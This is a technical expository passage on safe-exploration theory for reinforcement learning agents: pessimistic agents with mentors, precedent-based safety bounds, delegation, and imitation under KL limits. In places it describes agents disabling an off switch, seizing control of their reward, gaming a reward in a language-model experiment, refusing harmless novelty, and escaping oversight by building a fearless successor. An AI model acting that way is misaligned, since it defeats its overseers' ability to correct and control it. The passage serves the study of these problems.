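The proof uses an environment $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. The agent's class has to contain $\mu_E$, so Cohen and Hutter take the class of all environments that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. They consider events that a program can detect within similar limits from the history and the latest action. A program for $\mu_E$ then needs only the program for $\mu$, a detector for $E$ and an instruction to switch to reward 0.

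Let $c_E$ be the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both environments make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights at $c_E$. If $\mu_E$ has a weight above $1-\beta$, it must be in the agent's set, because the other environments together hold less than $\beta$. Any plan whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the agent asks the mentor. Either way, the agent itself does not cause $E$.

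The argument could fail only if the weight of $\mu$ fell so low that $\mu_E$ dropped out of the set. This is unlikely, because the evidence comes from $\mu$ itself. The number $1/w(\mu\mid h)$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with \$100 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching \$10,000. In the same way, if $\mu$ starts with weight 0.01, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.0001 is at most 1%. Putting the steps together gives the bound

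$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.1$, the denominator is 0.001.

| $\beta$ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0% |
| 0.9999 | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99% |
| 0.999999 | 99.9% |

An agent that is 99.9% pessimistic gets no guarantee here, and 99% safety requires $\beta = 0.99999$. The proof covers all events with $c_E \geq 0.1$ at once, because they depend on the same condition, that the weight of $\mu$ stays high enough. The 1% chance of failure therefore does not add up across these events.

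However, the example's weights are generous. Under the standard recipe of $2^{-K}$, a ratio of 0.1 means that detecting the event and switching the reward takes only about 3.3 bits. If it takes 100 bits, $c_E$ is about $8\times10^{-31}$, and for 99% safety $\beta$ must be within about $8\times10^{-35}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that $w(\mu)$, the weight of the truth, is less of a problem because a long initial period of mentor-led actions can raise it. If $w(\mu)$ rose to 0.5, the $\beta$ in the example could drop to 0.9995. But such a period doesn't change $c_E$ unless $E$ happens.

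### Many small hells in place of one large one

Like the environment $\nu$ behind the dogmatic prior, $\mu_E$ sends the agent to hell if it does something forbidden. The two environments differ in who decides what is forbidden and in how much weight the environment needs to deter the agent.

| | Dogmatic hell $\nu$ | Precedent hell $\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|
| What it punishes | Any departure from $\pi$ | The event $E$ |
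| Origin of the target | The designer picks $\pi$ | Every detectable event has its own hell |
| Weight it needs | A large share, 99% in the earlier examples | Anything above $1-\beta$ |
| After one rewarded violation | The whole fear ends | The fear of that event ends |

AIXI averages over environments, so a hell with little weight barely changes the result. This agent instead takes the minimum over a set of environments, so any one of them can rule out a plan by giving it a low value. With $\beta=0.99999$, a weight just above 0.001% is enough to put a hell in that set. The designer doesn't have to add these hells, because a class that contains $\mu$ and can detect $E$ also contains $\mu_E$.

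Having many separate hells also makes the caution harder to lose. The dogmatic robot lost its fear of the ledge after one ordinary reward on the meadow. For the pessimistic robot, entering the meadow and stepping onto the ledge have separate hells. The reward rules out the first, but the second remains if it had enough weight to be in the set.

The veto also prevents the failure in which a dogmatic agent disabled its off switch. If nobody has ever disabled the switch and the corresponding $\mu_E$ is in the set, disabling it has a worst-case value of 0. If obeying also has a worst-case value of 0, the pessimistic agent will ask the mentor. More generally, Cohen and Hutter state that, with the probability in their bound, causing an unprecedented event does not increase the agent's worst-case reward.

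Unlike the dogmatic prior, this one can protect other people. The dogmatic robot had no reason to stop leaking fuel into the village well, but such a leak is also an event. If a program can work out from the robot's records that the next action would cause the first leak, the set may contain an environment that punishes that action, even if the actual reward doesn't depend on the well. But if the leak began before anyone noticed, the robot has a precedent for leaking, and the theorem no longer gives it a reason to stop.

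Cohen and Hutter make a similar, informal argument about an agent that could seize control of its own reward. The agent might find it plausible that its reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and also plausible that its reward is how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent may gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent with both explanations in its set uses the second to evaluate the seizure, which presumably gives it a low value. Cohen and Hutter warn readers to take the danger more seriously than this reassurance, since neither argument is rigorous.

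### The four tests and the remaining role of the prior

Pessimism about probable environments does better on the tests of principled caution than the dogmatic prior or pessimism about missing probability. The agent fears actions it has not seen the mentor take. A robot that has seen the mentor drive only on the road will fear the ledge, but it would fear the road if the mentor had driven only on the ledge. Swapping the two actions' labels does not change which one it fears, just as it would not change a fear based on records of falls. However, the agent treats an untried shortcut through an empty field much as it treats an untried route off a cliff.

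On any reference machine, each detectable event has a $\beta$ that makes the agent safe, because a prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class also gives positive weight to $\mu_E$. But once the designer has fixed $\beta$, the machine determines which events the guarantee covers. If describing the switch to hell takes ten more bits on a new machine, $c_E$ is divided by 1,024, and the example would then need a $\beta$ of about 0.99999999.

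The theorem does supply the guarantee that the dogmatic prior lacked. An operator who accepts a risk $\delta$ of the agent causing $E$ first can set

$$\beta = 1-\delta\,c_E\,w(\mu).$$

No operator knows the true environment's weight, and the theorem was meant to cover events that no one has described. The formula relates caution to risk, but someone still has to guess $\beta$.

Evidence can also reduce the robot's fear, but only if it comes through the mentor's actions. As with the earlier robots, watching expendable machines may not help, since hell could still begin at the robot's own first step. If the mentor takes that step for the robot and the rewards continue, this hell is ruled out. A mentor who knows the mountain can do this without taking a fatal risk. One crossing may not be enough, since the second would also be unprecedented, and a different hell could begin there. Each later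 hell takes slightly longer to describe, so after enough crossings the remaining hells have too little weight for the robot to plan for them.

The mentor also limits the damage from a bad prior. Suppose a pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ inherits the prior of the dogmatic guesser, which followed the rule "1, then 0, then 0" in a world of 1s. (A wrong guess now earns a tiny reward, since the theory excludes true rewards of 0.) The agent's set contains only $\nu$, so without a mentor it would stick to the rule even more stubbornly than AIXI. But about 1% of its draws are ordinary environments. If it knows that the mentor always guesses 1, and this policy is worth 0.95 there, it will ask the mentor about a third of those times. On average, about 480 steps pass before the mentor breaks the rule on the agent's behalf and the reward refutes $\nu$.

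Thompson sampling overcame the same prior by acting on similar random draws. The pessimistic agent uses its draws only to decide whether to ask the mentor. So a dogmatic prior can keep the agent below the mentor's level for a while, but not forever. Whether the agent ever rises above that level still depends on the prior.

### What the caution costs

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. The idea of the proof is that a mentor with a lasting advantage would keep the agent asking, so the agent would learn what the mentor's actions lead to over one step, two steps and so on. Any remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

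The agent can match the mentor's average reward without copying the mentor's actions. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor flips a fair coin, for an average of 3/4. For every $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses heads clearly more than half the time.

This example shows a weakness in the precedent theorem. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. $E$ would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is in charge. For $\beta$ close to 1, the theorem implies that the agent will probably not take the final step, so the mentor almost certainly takes it. The agent's earlier choices bring $E$ within one step, and an ordinary flip by the mentor completes it. A mentor who would be safe alone may therefore not be safe when taking over from an agent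 that has been making its own decisions.

The performance results hold only in the limit and don't limit how long the agent may take to catch up. A very high $\beta$ may also make the agent perform poorly. Cohen and Hutter cite Chris Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme pessimism, which always plans for the worst possible return, did more harm than good in experiments. Their own agent ignores the least probable environments, but with the example's $\beta$ of 0.99999, it leaves very little out.

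They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and that people often miss such patterns, which is a reason to expect the agent to outperform many human mentors. But at the levels of $\beta$ that make the safety bound useful, the agent is sure to exploit a pattern only if its observations make the pattern far more certain than 99%. Raising $\beta$ therefore strengthens the safety guarantee but reduces the agent's chance of outperforming its mentor.

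### A mentor without pessimism

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) follows its theorem about destruction with an agent called Mentee, which has a mentor but no pessimism. Most of the time Mentee maximises expected reward under its mixture, as AIXI does. It decides when to ask its mentor much as Inq decides when to explore, and asks more often when it expects to learn more from following the mentor for a while. If its horizon stays bounded, Mentee also comes to match its mentor and asks ever less often.

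Mentee was tested on the same trap-filled grid as the asymptotically optimal agents, with a mentor who knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other three agents had no such help, so the result is stronger evidence that a mentor who knows every trap is valuable than that Mentee uses one well. Outperforming the mentor also took less skill than it might seem, because the mentor was not looking for rewards.

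Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that it might still reach a destructive state while exploiting what it believes. If Mentee underestimated the risk on the ledge, it could take the ledge even when it wasn't exploring.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) obtained a stronger performance result for a much smaller class. The agent has finitely many hypotheses about its world and its advisor, with finitely many states and actions. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some fixed probability of taking the best action. The agent samples a hypothesis and plans to follow the best policy for it, but takes each action only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

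Kosoy proved that the loss compared with the best policy, as a share of the total possible reward, is at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. That factor is 0.1 when $\gamma=0.9999$ and 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99999999$, so the bound shrinks as the agent becomes more patient. The loss includes any reward lost to traps, which asymptotic optimality does not count. But the constant grows with the number of hypotheses $N$ at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, so the result does not extend to a prior over all computable environments.

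### What the guarantees take for granted

The precedent theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to the agent's class. If the real world takes more time or memory to simulate than the class allows, the class may contain no environment like $\mu_E$, and the proof doesn't apply. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* recommends worst-case evaluation partly for agents whose class may be wrong in this way, but planning for the worst case in a set that omits the true environment may not protect against harm in that environment.

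The theorem also allows the mentor to cause any event. Cohen and Hutter ask less of the mentor than schemes in which a supervisor watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. Their mentor has to avoid dangerous actions when choosing what to do, but never has to recognise them as dangerous. For example, a pilot may be unable to tell that a strange sequence of commands would crash the aircraft, and still be very unlikely to enter it.

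Finally, no one can run the agent with a large class of environments. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates its policy, but the algorithm is practical only for very simple classes. They offer the agent as a model for faster methods.

### Later work on asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent whose payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent wants to maximise the product of these chances, so small risks compound. A 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues showed that, without useful assumptions about the mentor, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting,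 where mistakes are not fatal, then both the rate of asking and the shortfall relative to the mentor can go to zero. Cohen and Hutter avoid the negative result with a similar restriction, requiring the mentor's policy to have positive weight in the agent's prior.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why the usual standard for learning algorithms is too weak when mistakes can be irreversible. That standard lets total losses grow, provided they grow more slowly than the number of steps. An algorithm could lose 100 units in 10,000 steps and 1,000 units in a million and still meet it. If each unit is an irreversible disaster, the total itself must shrink towards zero as the planned number of steps increases.

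*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) also keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, but uses it to predict harm. The set contains every theory whose weight is large enough, as judged by a threshold $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta=0.01$, the threshold must be below 0.0001. The result relies on the same fair-game argument as the precedent theorem and has the same limitation, since choosing $\alpha$ this way requires knowing the true theory's prior weight, which nobody knows.

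In their 2025 paper on KL regularisation, Cohen and colleagues applied pessimism to predictions about the mentor. A Bayesian imitator has to give some weight to the hypothesis that the mentor will behave as usual until some simple, unprecedented event and then switch to maximising reward. This hypothesis uses the construction of $\mu_E$ in a model of the mentor. Its weight is small, but the imitator averages it in, so an agent penalised only for departing from the imitator can make the switch with a small penalty.

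Cohen and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with a language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but it had to stay close to the original model's way of writing. Under the looser of two limits, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They doubt that a teacher would behave like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory, but it shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that no human demonstrated, with only a small departure from the original model.

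Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it. Suppose one model gives the mentor a 90% probability of taking the road and 10% of taking the ledge, and another gives 70% and 30%. The imitator then takes the road with probability 70% and the ledge with probability 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 20%. If a third plausible model gives the ledge 0%, the imitator never takes the ledge and asks for help with probability 30%. Other agents treat missing probability as death or as the worst possible outcome, but this one uses it as the probability of asking for help.

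For a suitable threshold, such an imitator will probably never give an action more probability than the real mentor would. Cohen and colleagues report that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so the probability of asking must approach zero but can do so slowly. An imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would meet this condition and still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate the imitator, and they hesitate to recommend using a small collection of models instead without strong grounds to think it covers every relevant possibility.

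In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen returned to an agent that averages over its environments, and made the hell it imagines much worse. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards down to $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. It follows a mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance that hell begins at once and lasts forever is enough to make it do so. A dogmatic prior needed to put 99% of its weight on hell for a similar effect, because its hell was worth 0.

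Their safety result says that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, it does not involve the weight of the true environment. It still depends on the reference machine, through the length of the program and the constant.

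Ebtekar and Cohen also show how many precedents the agent needs. If it causes $E$ for the $n$th time in the history, then

$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C} .$$

If the right-hand side is 100, the mentors must have caused $E$ at least nine times before the agent does. Simple events need more precedents than complicated ones, because a simple event makes a simpler trigger for hell.

The price of this protection is easier to calculate than the pessimistic agent's. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers out of fear is at most

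$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

or about 46,000 for $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a true environment with prior weight 0.01. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that the agent needs, and this limit with it. The agent also follows mentors at random times in order to learn from them. On the schedule in the paper, with the same $\gamma$, it spends about 19% of its time doing so around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. In return, it falls clearly short of its best mentor on a vanishing share of steps, with a stated rate that Cohen and Hutter's result lacked.

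The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may refuse a harmless success that none of its mentors could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. They also describe how the agent might get around the arrangement by building a successor that does not share its fear. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
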